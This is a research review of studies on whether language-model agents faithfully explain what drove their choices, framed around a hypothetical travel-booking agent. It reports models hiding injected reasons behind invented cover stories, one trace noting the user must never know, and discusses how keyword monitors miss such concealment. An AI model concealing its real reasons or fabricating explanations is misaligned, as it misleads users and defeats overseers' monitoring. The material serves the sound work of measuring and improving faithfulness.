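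Young describes the two least acknowledged cues as social-pressure cues and suggests that admitting deference may clash with training that rewards independent reasoning, whereas safety training encourages models to speak up about cheating. If so, the finding would be a concern for personal agents, which routinely defer to someone. The earlier-answer cue closely resembles Ruth's case. An agent that books a cheap hotel because its log shows a cheap hotel last time is following the sort of influence that Young's models acknowledged least.

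The ranking of cues by how often models acknowledge them varies across studies, however. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models acknowledged deferential cues in 17 to 47% of cases and leaked answers in only 1 to 3%. It also tentatively attributes its ranking to training, which may discourage models from admitting that they used privileged information. Because training can explain either ranking after the fact, neither explanation deserves much weight yet.

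Acknowledgment rates varied at least as much between models as between cues. In Young's data, they ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. Newer models acknowledged cues more often than older ones in the two families that allow a comparison.

### What reaches the visible answer

These rates from *Lie to Me* are for the reasoning trace, which a product may hide from its user. Young searched for words related to the cue and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but about 28.6% of the visible answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used them in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

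Some of this gap comes from the brevity of the answers. In the companion paper on traces and answers, Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that the most common pattern was a single-letter answer. The agent might reason for hundreds of words, identify the right option, decide to go along with the answer key, and then reply only "C". Such a reply omits the cause but doesn't give a false one, and an agent that had to explain itself might have said more.

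In other cases the visible answer gave a false account. DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, with a cue that pointed to a wrong option. The model noted a medical reason for the right option in its trace, but then defended the wrong one in its answer by claiming that diabetics produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits. This explanation appeared nowhere in the trace, yet a reader would have taken it for the reason behind the choice. Young also found that GPT-OSS-120B planned in its trace to omit from its answer that an option was false, which is direct evidence of concealment in at least a few cases.

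The professor cue ranked second from bottom when a judge read the reasoning, but it was the most openly reported cue when a program searched for keywords. In the cases where models followed it, they mentioned it in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time, more than for any other cue, and in neither place only 2.4% of the time. For the earlier-answer cue, the relevant words appeared only in the trace in 72.2% of cases. The effect of the scoring method on results is a problem for every study of this kind.

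### Thought injection

The experiments so far don't show whether a model had access to its reason when it explained itself. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to settling this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by writing the reason into the model's own reasoning, a method they call thought injection.

The experimenters prepared 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that models almost always include, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. Once the model had begun to reason, the experimenters inserted a first-person sentence saying that it should leave Einstein out, and why. The reason was either extreme (Einstein was human and the model hated humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). The model continued as if the sentence were its own and produced a list. The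 experimenters then asked why it had not mentioned Einstein.

They drew 100 lists for every combination of request, model and type of reason, which gave 30,000 lists with an injected reason, plus 15,000 without one for comparison. A reply counted as disclosure only if it restated the injected reason and presented it as the model's own. Another language model scored the replies, and on a sample of 500 it agreed with the majority of three human readers 93.6% of the time.

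| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an injected reason, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the injected sentence caused the omissions. When the models did not disclose the sentence, they usually gave another reason, which is substitution in the terms used for Ruth's agent. For example, they said they had wanted a diversity of fields or had concentrated on work from later in the century.

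Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when Einstein was missing from the list, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists. If they also asked it about lists that included Einstein, those replies could hardly disclose a reason for leaving him out, and the disclosure rates in the table would be too low. Even if every such reply was counted as a failure to disclose, correcting for this would raise DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%. Its rate for plausible reasons would rise from 35% to about 63%, so that figure is much less certain.

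#### Concealment or confabulation?

The answer depends on what was in the model's context when it was asked. Chat software often removes the model's earlier reasoning from a conversation before the next turn. Without that reasoning, the model could only guess why Einstein was missing, and its reply would be a confabulation.

Hao and colleagues print two full conversations with DeepSeek-R1, and in both the model's earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. In the first, the model recalled that it had excluded Einstein out of resentment, wrote that it could not reveal this, worked out a cover story about dates, and added that the user must never know. In the second, it had remarked while making the list that the user would not see its thoughts about leaving him out. When asked about the omission, it described it in its reasoning as a deliberate provocation that it now had to justify.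 A monitor searching for admissions of deceit would catch the first conversation but might well miss the second.

Hao and colleagues do not state whether the models could still see the reasoning in all 30,000 follow-ups, but the disclosure rates suggest that at least one model could. Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason in 70.9% of its replies, and it would seldom have guessed the sentence about pseudoscientific groups without seeing it. The same model disclosed the extreme reason in only 17.9% of replies. If it had the same access in both conditions, as the design implies, the difference must come from the reason itself, and most of the failures to disclose extreme reasons were concealment.

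The set-up made concealment more likely. In the printed conversations, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) said that the reasoning was private and that the user could not see it without the model's permission. Safety training may also have taught the models not to make hateful statements in any context. A model that held back because of this training would still be concealing its reason, but the result would not be evidence of a general habit of lying.

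While Qwen3-8B gave false explanations, its activations correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which Hao and colleagues take as a sign of something more systematic. The highest correlation for any item was 0.56. They did not compare these activations with those behind truthful explanations, so the same correlation could appear whenever the model explains itself politely.

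Two of the results bear on Ruth's agent. First, disclosure fell sharply when the reason was ugly, so an agent could give a sanitized account even if nobody designed it to. It might readily tell Ruth that it chose a hotel because she likes old buildings, but not mention that it also thought she was short of money. Second, disclosure depended on where the reason appeared. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, researchers put an instruction to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents in the user's message, the system prompt, or the model's reasoning. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model said that the user had asked for this. In the other two cases, it left Lincoln out and made up historical criteria to explain why. The case study covered only one model and one question, but a product may well put its notes about a user in the system prompt.

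### The cost of forcing disclosure

Mehta tried several ways of getting models to report influences they might otherwise leave out. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate at which they mentioned cues from 20.7% to 21.8%, which could be chance. Stronger warnings, tested on fewer models, raised it from 33.2% to 39.5% at most. The models mentioned cues far more often when Mehta directly instructed them to check the question for hints, state any they noticed, and say whether they would follow or ignore them. With this instruction, they mentioned the cue in every trial of the main experiment and in 85 to 90% of trials in a later one that used all seven cues.

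When Mehta gave the instruction with questions that contained no cue, the models still reported a cue in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). In another comparison, the share of correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and the share that followed the misleading cue rose from 29.5% to 53.2%.

The false reports may be less common than they look. Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", "metadata" and "notice", which would also match a reply like "I don't notice any hints". If Mehta scored the trials without cues in the same way, some of the 150 reports may have been correct statements that there were no hints. The same flaw could have inflated the perfect score in the main experiment.

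The loss of accuracy doesn't depend on that search, but Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so harder questions may account for part of the loss. The wording may also have contributed, because asking a model whether it will follow a hint presents following it as a reasonable option.

Even so, the experiment shows how the remedy could go wrong for Ruth. Suppose she tells her agent to list every fact about her that affected the booking, and it lists ten when only one mattered. She can't tell which one it was. Her instruction might also change the booking, the risk that Herrewijnen and colleagues pointed out, because an agent that has just written that Ruth is short of money might give that fact more weight.

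### Does leaving out a cue make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these experiments measure the wrong thing. The title is a response to the position paper by Barez and colleagues. They point out that a model's computation is spread over many components at once, while an explanation is a short line of text, so the explanation has to leave something out. Reasoning that omits a cue may be an incomplete report of what the model did without being false.

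They began by reproducing the usual result. On three sets of reasoning questions, when adding a cue changed the answers of three small models, the reasoning left out the cue at least 80% of the time. They then ran other tests on the reasoning that didn't mention the cue. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, and took a changed answer to mean that the reasoning had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one of them. In another test, they trained the model to forget single steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

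They also tested whether models leave out a cue only because their explanations are brief. If so, some other explanations of the same answer should include it. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* explanations would name the cue. For a professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For cues hidden in data tags or in marks beside the answers, it hardly rose as *k* increased.

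This is weaker support than it seems, because a user normally reads one explanation. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of naming the cue, the chance that at least one in sixteen would do so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A model can therefore score near 0.9 while leaving the cue out seven times in eight. The method does show that omission has more than one cause, since some cues appear with repeated sampling and others almost never do.

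Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the cue. Let c be the reasoning that the model wrote for the plain question, c_h the reasoning that it wrote with the cue present, and p the probability of the cued answer. Then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

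The direct effect is the cue's effect when the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is the effect of the reasoning written under the cue's influence, measured with the cue removed. For the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never named the professor. The nudged-reasoning hypothesis predicts this result. The results on two larger models were broadly similar, with some exceptions.

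Reasoning that omits a cue can still help produce the answer, so it isn't merely decorative, and developers can learn from studying it. But the account a user reads still leaves out the decisive cause, however much the rest of it contributed to the choice.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "faithfulness" means. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the planted-cue test measures whether a model reports a known influence, but not that it measures faithfulness in general. For questions about what an agent believes its user wants, the narrower measure is the relevant one. Their stronger objection is that rewarding models for naming planted cues may train them to name cues whether or not the cues had any effect. The test would count this as success.

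Their own measurements also have a weakness. The language model they used to detect mentions was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Their conclusions held when they repeated two of the tests on cases where the reasoning contained no cue words.

#### Mention and reliance

A separate objection is that the results depend on the scoring method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers from *Lie to Me*. A keyword search counted 74.4% as acknowledging the cue. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case by itself, gave 69.7%.

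The methods differed much more on the professor cue than they did overall. The keyword search and panel together found acknowledgments in 97.3% of cases, while Sonnet found them in 53.9%. In 883 cases the combined method found an acknowledgment and Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened in two. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changed which models looked trustworthy, with Qwen3.5-27B ranking first of 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

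The stricter question is better for Ruth. An agent could write, "You have been watching your spending lately. The Alba is closest to the venue, so I booked it." A keyword search would pass this explanation because it mentions her spending, even though it misleads her by giving location as the reason for the booking. Sonnet's verdicts aren't a gold standard either, since Young checked the methods only against each other, not against human readers.

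Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the cue 39% of the time in Anthropic's study, and 74.8% or 94.8% of the time in Young's, where the cues were also more explicit and the model may have been a later version. Still, by every method Young tried, between 17% and 30% of the answers changed by a cue came with reasoning that did not acknowledge it.

### From a one-line cue to months of history

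An exam cue is about the easiest influence for a model to report, because it is a single sentence in the same prompt as the question and the model can quote it. Models often leave out even this, so Ruth has no reason to assume that an agent with a year of her messages will name the message that determined a booking.

These rates don't carry over to personal agents, because the cues in these experiments are mostly misleading, and several amount to cheating, whereas an agent is supposed to use what it knows about its user. The little evidence available suggests that models are less open about legitimate influences. According to Young's review, Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles in 2025 and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model may comment on a hint because something seems wrong with it,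 and use a good one without mentioning it. If that holds for personal agents, they would be least likely to mention the notes they rely on most smoothly.

A long history also may not contain any single sentence that the agent could report as the influence. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could pick up preferences that users had only implied over many conversations. Accuracy was 48.9% when the preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype, which suggests that the models relied on stereotypes. An agent that chooses this way is acting on a general association in its weights, triggered by dozens of small details, so there is no keyword for a classifier to find.

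Bookings also vary from run to run, which makes the third step harder. Suppose an agent books the Alba on 40% of runs without the history of money worries and on 60% of runs with it. At least a third of the Alba bookings in the second group were then influenced by that history, but researchers can't tell which ones to examine. An honest agent also wouldn't have to mention money in every explanation. Researchers would have to estimate how much the history affects the agent's bookings over many runs and compare this with how much the agent says it does.

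## Experiments that compare reported weights with the weights behind the choices

Planted cues work well for testing influences that researchers can add to a prompt and remove. But much of what an agent believes about its user is a matter of degree, such as how much Ruth would pay for a quieter room or a shorter flight. To measure the influence of such beliefs, researchers collect many of the model's choices, estimate how much weight each attribute had in them, and compare those weights with the ones the model reports.

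### Estimating the weights

Economists use the method to infer what people would pay for things. The experimenter offers the agent many pairs of options, records which option it picks each time, and fits a logistic model to the choices. If the options are flights that differ in price and duration, the model gives each flight a score

U = (weight per dollar × price) + (weight per hour × hours)

and the probability that the agent picks flight A over flight B is

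P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. These are the agent's revealed weights. The pairs must involve a trade-off, because an agent that dislikes both cost and delay will pick the cheaper, faster flight whatever its exact weights are.

Suppose Ruth's agent also books her flights, and the fitted weights are −0.010 per dollar and −0.30 per hour. Dividing the hourly weight by the dollar weight shows that the agent will pay up to $30 to save an hour. But when Ruth asks, it tells her, "You would pay $100 to save an hour." At the same price weight, that statement implies a weight of −1.00 per hour. Flight A costs $300 and takes 9 hours, while flight B costs $420 and takes 6.

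| | Score of A | Score of B | Favoured flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed weights ($30 an hour) | −5.7 | −6.0 | A, with probability 0.57 |
| Stated trade-off ($100 an hour) | −12.0 | −10.2 | B, with probability 0.86 |

Flight B costs $120 more than Flight A and saves three hours, or $40 per hour saved. An agent that said "$35 an hour" would be slightly off, but Ruth would still correctly expect it to choose A, while "$100 an hour" leads her to expect B. A single booking would hardly expose the error, since the agent picks B 43% of the time anyway. Over ten such bookings, the revealed weights predict that the agent will choose A about six times, compared with once or twice under the stated trade-off.

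Trade-offs are safer to compare than raw weights, which also depend on how consistently the agent chooses. An agent with weights of −0.005 and −0.15 still trades $30 for an hour, but less consistently, and picks A with probability 0.54. Neither the reported trade-off nor the one behind the agent's choices shows what Ruth herself would pay. If she would pay $100 to save an hour, the agent's account is accurate but unfaithful, and its bookings need fixing rather than its account.

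The fit can also include influences that an agent is unlikely to mention. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents on lists of eight products and gave each list position its own weight. Without the position weights, a habit of picking the first item would look like noise or distort the other weights.

### Hidden preferences and reported weights

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) compared reported and revealed weights directly. The researchers made up 100 pairings of a character with a type of purchase, such as Macbeth choosing condos or Thor choosing refrigerators. The options in each pairing differed on five attributes, and each attribute was given a random weight between −100 and +100. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not guess his preferences from common sense.

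The experiment then had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained them further) on 5,000 choices, 50 for each character. The training data showed which option each character preferred but never the weights.
2. They had each model make 50 new choices for each character and estimated its revealed weights by logistic regression. These correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.
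3. They showed each model further pairs and asked only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100. They averaged ten such reports per character.

Each choice and each report came from a separate conversation, so a model could not infer the weights by looking back at its choices.

After fine-tuning, the reported weights correlated with the revealed ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For reports from the original models, which had not been fine-tuned on the 5,000 choices, the correlations with the same revealed weights were only 0.10 and −0.01. This comparison is close to the outsider standard that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, and the fine-tuned models clearly met it.

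Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights. They gave each model the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They then tested the models on 100 characters and purchases that had not appeared in any training, so the models had to choose by their own ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal. Training on reports raised the correlation for these untrained preferences from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

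The result for new characters is harder to interpret than the others because a model could use common sense for both its choices and its reports. If it chooses the cereal most people would like and then reports what most people like, it will score well without any access to its own decisions. The wording of the question may also explain part of the gain. The model was asked how "heavily" it had weighted each attribute but was not told that a negative number means "less is better". A model that took the question to be about importance would give a positive number for an attribute the character dislikes, and would learn the convention from examples of correct reports.

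Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves considerable error. If the revealed weights are spread as evenly as the hidden ones, someone guessing them without any report would typically be off by about 58 points on the scale from −100 to 100. With the first set of reports, the typical error would be about 50 points, and with the reports after training, a little under 40. Ruth would usually learn which attributes mattered most to the agent and in which direction, but she could not rely on a figure such as "$100 an hour".

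People do not do much better, since the highest correlation anyone has found between their reported and true weights is about 0.80, according to Plunkett and colleagues. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options such as homes to rent and then described how they had chosen. The participants were often highly accurate, more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, though accuracy varied widely from person to person. Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers is therefore a poor guide to ordinary choices in which the attributes are in plain view.

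The accuracy of reports also depends on the model and its stage of training. Atkinson and colleagues, whose training runs showed that a model can choose well before it can report accurately, repeated the experiment on open models of several sizes. Early in training, the weights revealed by the choices of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its reported weights correlated with the revealed ones at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The smaller models learned to choose about as well, but none learned to report the new preferences reliably. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reported and revealed weights even ended up negative, so a user who believed their reports would have done worse than one who ignored them. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for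 this. Ruth can't tell from good bookings whether her agent resembles the early model or the late one.

Ruth's agent is more likely to rely on a few notes in its prompt than on preferences it learned in training. Because the agent can reread those notes, reporting should be easier when it bases the booking on them, but rereading them doesn't help when it bases the booking on something else.

### What a line about the user does to the weights

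*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* varied the information that models received about the traveller and measured how their revealed weights changed. The researchers gave 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and several extras, such as club access. Dividing an attribute's weight by the price weight gives how much of the user's money the model would spend to get that attribute.

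With no information about the traveller, the models would pay between HK$849 and HK$1,874 a night for club access, compared with HK$437 in a study of human guests. They valued a harbour view less than people did, at HK$116 to HK$511 compared with HK$771. The researchers then added either examples of the user's past choices or a short description of the user.

Three past choices of the more expensive room multiplied what the models would pay for club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and about 10 for Gemini. Three choices of the cheaper room generally lowered the amounts. A single choice of the cheaper room had less predictable effects. One hand-made example with very different rooms lowered every valuation for Llama and Gemini but raised nearly all of them for GPT-4o.

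The descriptions had stronger effects. When the prompt described the user as a student travelling on the smallest possible budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of cases. The researchers point out that even a thrifty traveller might pay slightly more for a refundable room. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied price for club access was HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. This was probably because the price weight, which the calculation divides by, had fallen almost to zero. When the researchers added three expensive past choices to this description, Gemini began to prefer higher prices, and the calculation no longer made sense.

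The study did not ask the models to report their trade-offs, so it does not measure faithfulness. It does show the kind of behavior a faithful report would have to describe. If Ruth's notes include "short of money", her agent may ignore everything except price, as Gemini did with the student. "You like good value" would describe that rule poorly, because it suggests that the agent also considered quality.

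Some influences on the models' valuations had nothing to do with the traveller. The prompt described the club in some detail, including its breakfast and evening cocktails. Cutting this to a bare mention reduced Llama's valuation from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Adding two sentences about beautiful boats and sunsets roughly doubled what Gemini would pay for the harbour view and more than quadrupled it for the other models. Swapping the order of the two rooms changed GPT-4o's valuation of the view from HK$116 to HK$365. An agent might therefore tell Ruth that it chose a room because she likes a view, when it chose the room because the hotel wrote more about its view than its competitors did.

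### When there is no single set of weights

The comparison assumes that the agent chooses by one stable set of weights and reports one stable set. The hotel study gives reason to doubt this stability in choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested it in statements about what a user would pay.

In one experiment, a model read a description of a user's preferences and answered two types of question. The first type asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. The second gave the prices of two items and asked how far one price would have to change before the user had no preference between them. The two types of answer should be consistent. Suppose the model says that Ruth would pay at most $500 for flight A and $650 for flight B. At their actual prices of $300 and $420, A leaves her $200 better off and B leaves her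 $230 better off, so B could cost $30 more before she stopped preferring it. If the model answers $90 when asked directly, no single set of values fits all its answers.

Ford and colleagues ran this check on flights, apartments and hotels with six models. They found large inconsistencies that remained after they averaged repeated answers, and the largest were between the two types of question. The researchers let each item have any value, so a more complicated formula for combining price, duration and comfort would not remove the conflict. They assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget.

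Ruth's agent could therefore answer "$100 an hour" to one wording of her question and "$40 an hour" to another. If a researcher used only one wording, their verdict on the agent's faithfulness would depend on which one they used.

Forcing a model to answer can create a mismatch as well. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models said they ranked 16 values of their own, rather than a user's preferences, with the priorities they showed in dilemmas. The values included truthfulness and privacy. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between stated and revealed priorities rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model no longer had to pick one of two values in stating its priorities and could reply that they were equal or that it depended. This removed weak preferences from the stated ranking. When models could give such replies in the dilemmas too, the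 correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them because few clear choices remained.

An agent that has to rate how much Ruth cares about a minibar will likewise produce a number even if the minibar never affects its bookings. A fair test should let it say that an attribute makes no difference. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away.

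### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

An explanation can be useful without giving exact weights. If the agent tells Ruth that it put price first, she should be better able to predict what it will book next time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether explanations improve such predictions. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question with one or two details changed. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.

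The researchers ran the test on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about health, income and employment, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations made the predictions more accurate for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because there is less room to improve when the predictor is usually right already, they also calculated the share of its errors that the explanation removed:

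share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, removes 30% of the errors. The actual shares ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

This is good evidence that explanations contain information about how a model decides, but much of that information does not come from self-knowledge. The share of errors removed was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller with an unrelated model's explanation, depending on the model family. Claude models' own explanations removed 30.2% of the errors, and an unrelated model's removed 28.0%, about nine-tenths as many. The remaining tenth suggests that models know something about themselves that an unrelated model can't infer from the answer.

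Explanations can also make predictions worse. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on such moral dilemmas, where they removed 6% of the errors, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes. The researchers describe their measure as an average, with no guarantee about the worst case.

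There is less evidence from shopping tasks, but it is also favourable. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that the attributes agents mentioned in their reasoning and saved notes matched fairly well with those that measurably affected their choices. The researchers suspected that the agents considered ratings first, then price, then any promotional nudge, but this order was hard to find in the text. Ruth might learn from such reasoning that price mattered, but not that her agent had used it only to choose between hotels with equal ratings.

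### From reasons to conclusions to actions

An account may also fail at a particular step, when the agent reasons badly from what it believes about the user or reaches a conclusion and then does something else. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these steps in a poker simulator, where a program can calculate a sensible move for each hand.

To test whether agents acted on their conclusions, Wang asked them to write their decision on a labelled line before making a move. The move contradicted the written decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang instead used a program to extract the conclusion from ordinary prose, the apparent contradiction rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. The program searched for phrases such as "should raise" and often picked up a move that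 the agent had considered and rejected. The scoring method therefore produced much of the apparent unfaithfulness, as it did in the planted-cue experiments.

The low rates offer limited reassurance because the agent writes the label just before the move and only has to repeat it. They show that a stated decision predicts the agent's next move well, but not that the stated reasons produced the decision.

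Wang tested the agents' stated reasons by having them write down four things: their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to justify paying to stay in the hand, the rule for comparing the two, and their decision. In one example, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed about 17%. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised the bet, but it only matched the existing bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Haiku broke its own rule in about 11% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in about 3%. Of Haiku's 218 violations, 99.5% were on the cautious side. Arithmetic errors would have gone both ways, so something else was biasing the decisions towards caution. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, it broke the rule about half as often.

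Ruth's agent could fail in the same way. It might write that she would pay $100 to save an hour and that flight B costs only $40 per hour saved, then book flight A because B "seems expensive". By those figures, it should have booked B. Comparing the stated decision with the booking would reveal no problem, because both would be flight A. A reader would notice the agent's preference for low prices only by checking the decision against the stated trade-off.

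In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler world, where an agent moves around a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used one model, gpt-oss-20b, and asked it about its surroundings in separate queries. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction but still chose to move that way.

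They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it name a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions for which they had collected reports. At least one of its six reports about the current state of the grid switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these changes (2.1%). All six reports stayed correct in 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a bad one. So a model's reported beliefs can stay the same while its choice changes.

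In the typical decision, the model's preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, which matters for anyone who reads the reasoning as an account of the choice. The text still had some influence, because inserting a sentence that endorsed a different move usually changed the model's preference, though less often once the model was confident.

Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move according to its own beliefs and preferences. They call this loss the belief–action gap:

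gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

They read the beliefs from the model's activations and inferred the preferences from its moves. On average, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The model's moves became more consistent even though the beliefs they could read from its activations became less precise, so a clearer picture of the grid does not explain the change. The estimate of the preferences is weak, however. It predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The mismatches between reports and moves are firmer evidence because they do not depend on that estimate, although they come from a single small model in a toy world.

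### The one booking that the user asks about

Ruth asks why her agent booked this flight, not how it behaves on average. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared stated and revealed reasons one choice at a time. They gave models pairs of options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In one set of questions, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that had mattered most.

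The researchers fitted a logistic model to 400 of these problems, shown in several orders, and tested it on 100 others. To find what drove a choice, they multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the options. For Ruth's flights, price favours A by 0.010 × 120 = 1.2 and time favours B by 0.30 × 3 = 0.9. If the agent books A, price is the revealed driver.

Across eight model settings and three subjects, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one driving its choices, according to those weights, only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with it. When the researchers replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of a label's border, the models almost never named it, which shows that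 they were not naming attributes at random.

The 61% match rate probably makes the explanations look less accurate than they are. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that best supported the option their fitted model predicted. When that prediction was wrong, about a fifth of the time, the driver supported the option the AI model had rejected, so an AI model explaining its actual choice would name a different attribute. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices would be 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76%. Some of the remaining mismatches must be near ties, in which two attributes counted almost equally and naming either would be fair. Even so, an AI model whose choices follow a regular pattern may name the wrong reason for a substantial minority of them.

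A reported weight can match an agent's choices on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of trip. Suppose Ruth's agent gives up $100 to save an hour on work trips but only $10 on holidays. A researcher who pools all her flights might estimate about $50, so an agent that says "you would pay $50 to save an hour" would pass the test. Flight B costs $40 for each hour saved, so Ruth would expect the agent to choose B for any trip. For her holiday, however, it would favour A, and the report that passed the test would give her the wrong explanation for that booking.

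Fitting separate weights for work trips and holidays would reveal the problem, but a researcher would do this only if they already suspected that the purpose of the trip mattered. Having few choices to analyze also limits the method. Plunkett and colleagues used 50 choices for each character, all of the same type, while Ruth may fly six times a year. A researcher could instead present her agent with hundreds of invented flights, if the agent treats them like real ones and its notes about her do not change in the meantime.

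## Readings of what the model represents about its user

Testing an agent on hundreds of invented flights can show how it usually weighs price against time, but not what it assumed about Ruth during one booking. To find that out, researchers look at the model's activations while it works. If they contain something like "short of money" while the agent tells Ruth only that she likes to walk, a reading could expose the mismatch. Researchers disagree about how much such readings prove.

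### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To train one for "short of money", a researcher collects conversations with users who are short of money and users who aren't, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer. Training finds a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. With activations h, weights v and a constant b, the probe's estimate is

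P(short of money) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b))

The researcher then checks the estimates on conversations not used in training. Accurate estimates show that the activations contain information about the user's finances, but the model may never use it.

Steering tests whether it matters. The weights define a direction, and the researcher adds a multiple N of that direction to the activations while the model writes:

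h_steered = h + N·v

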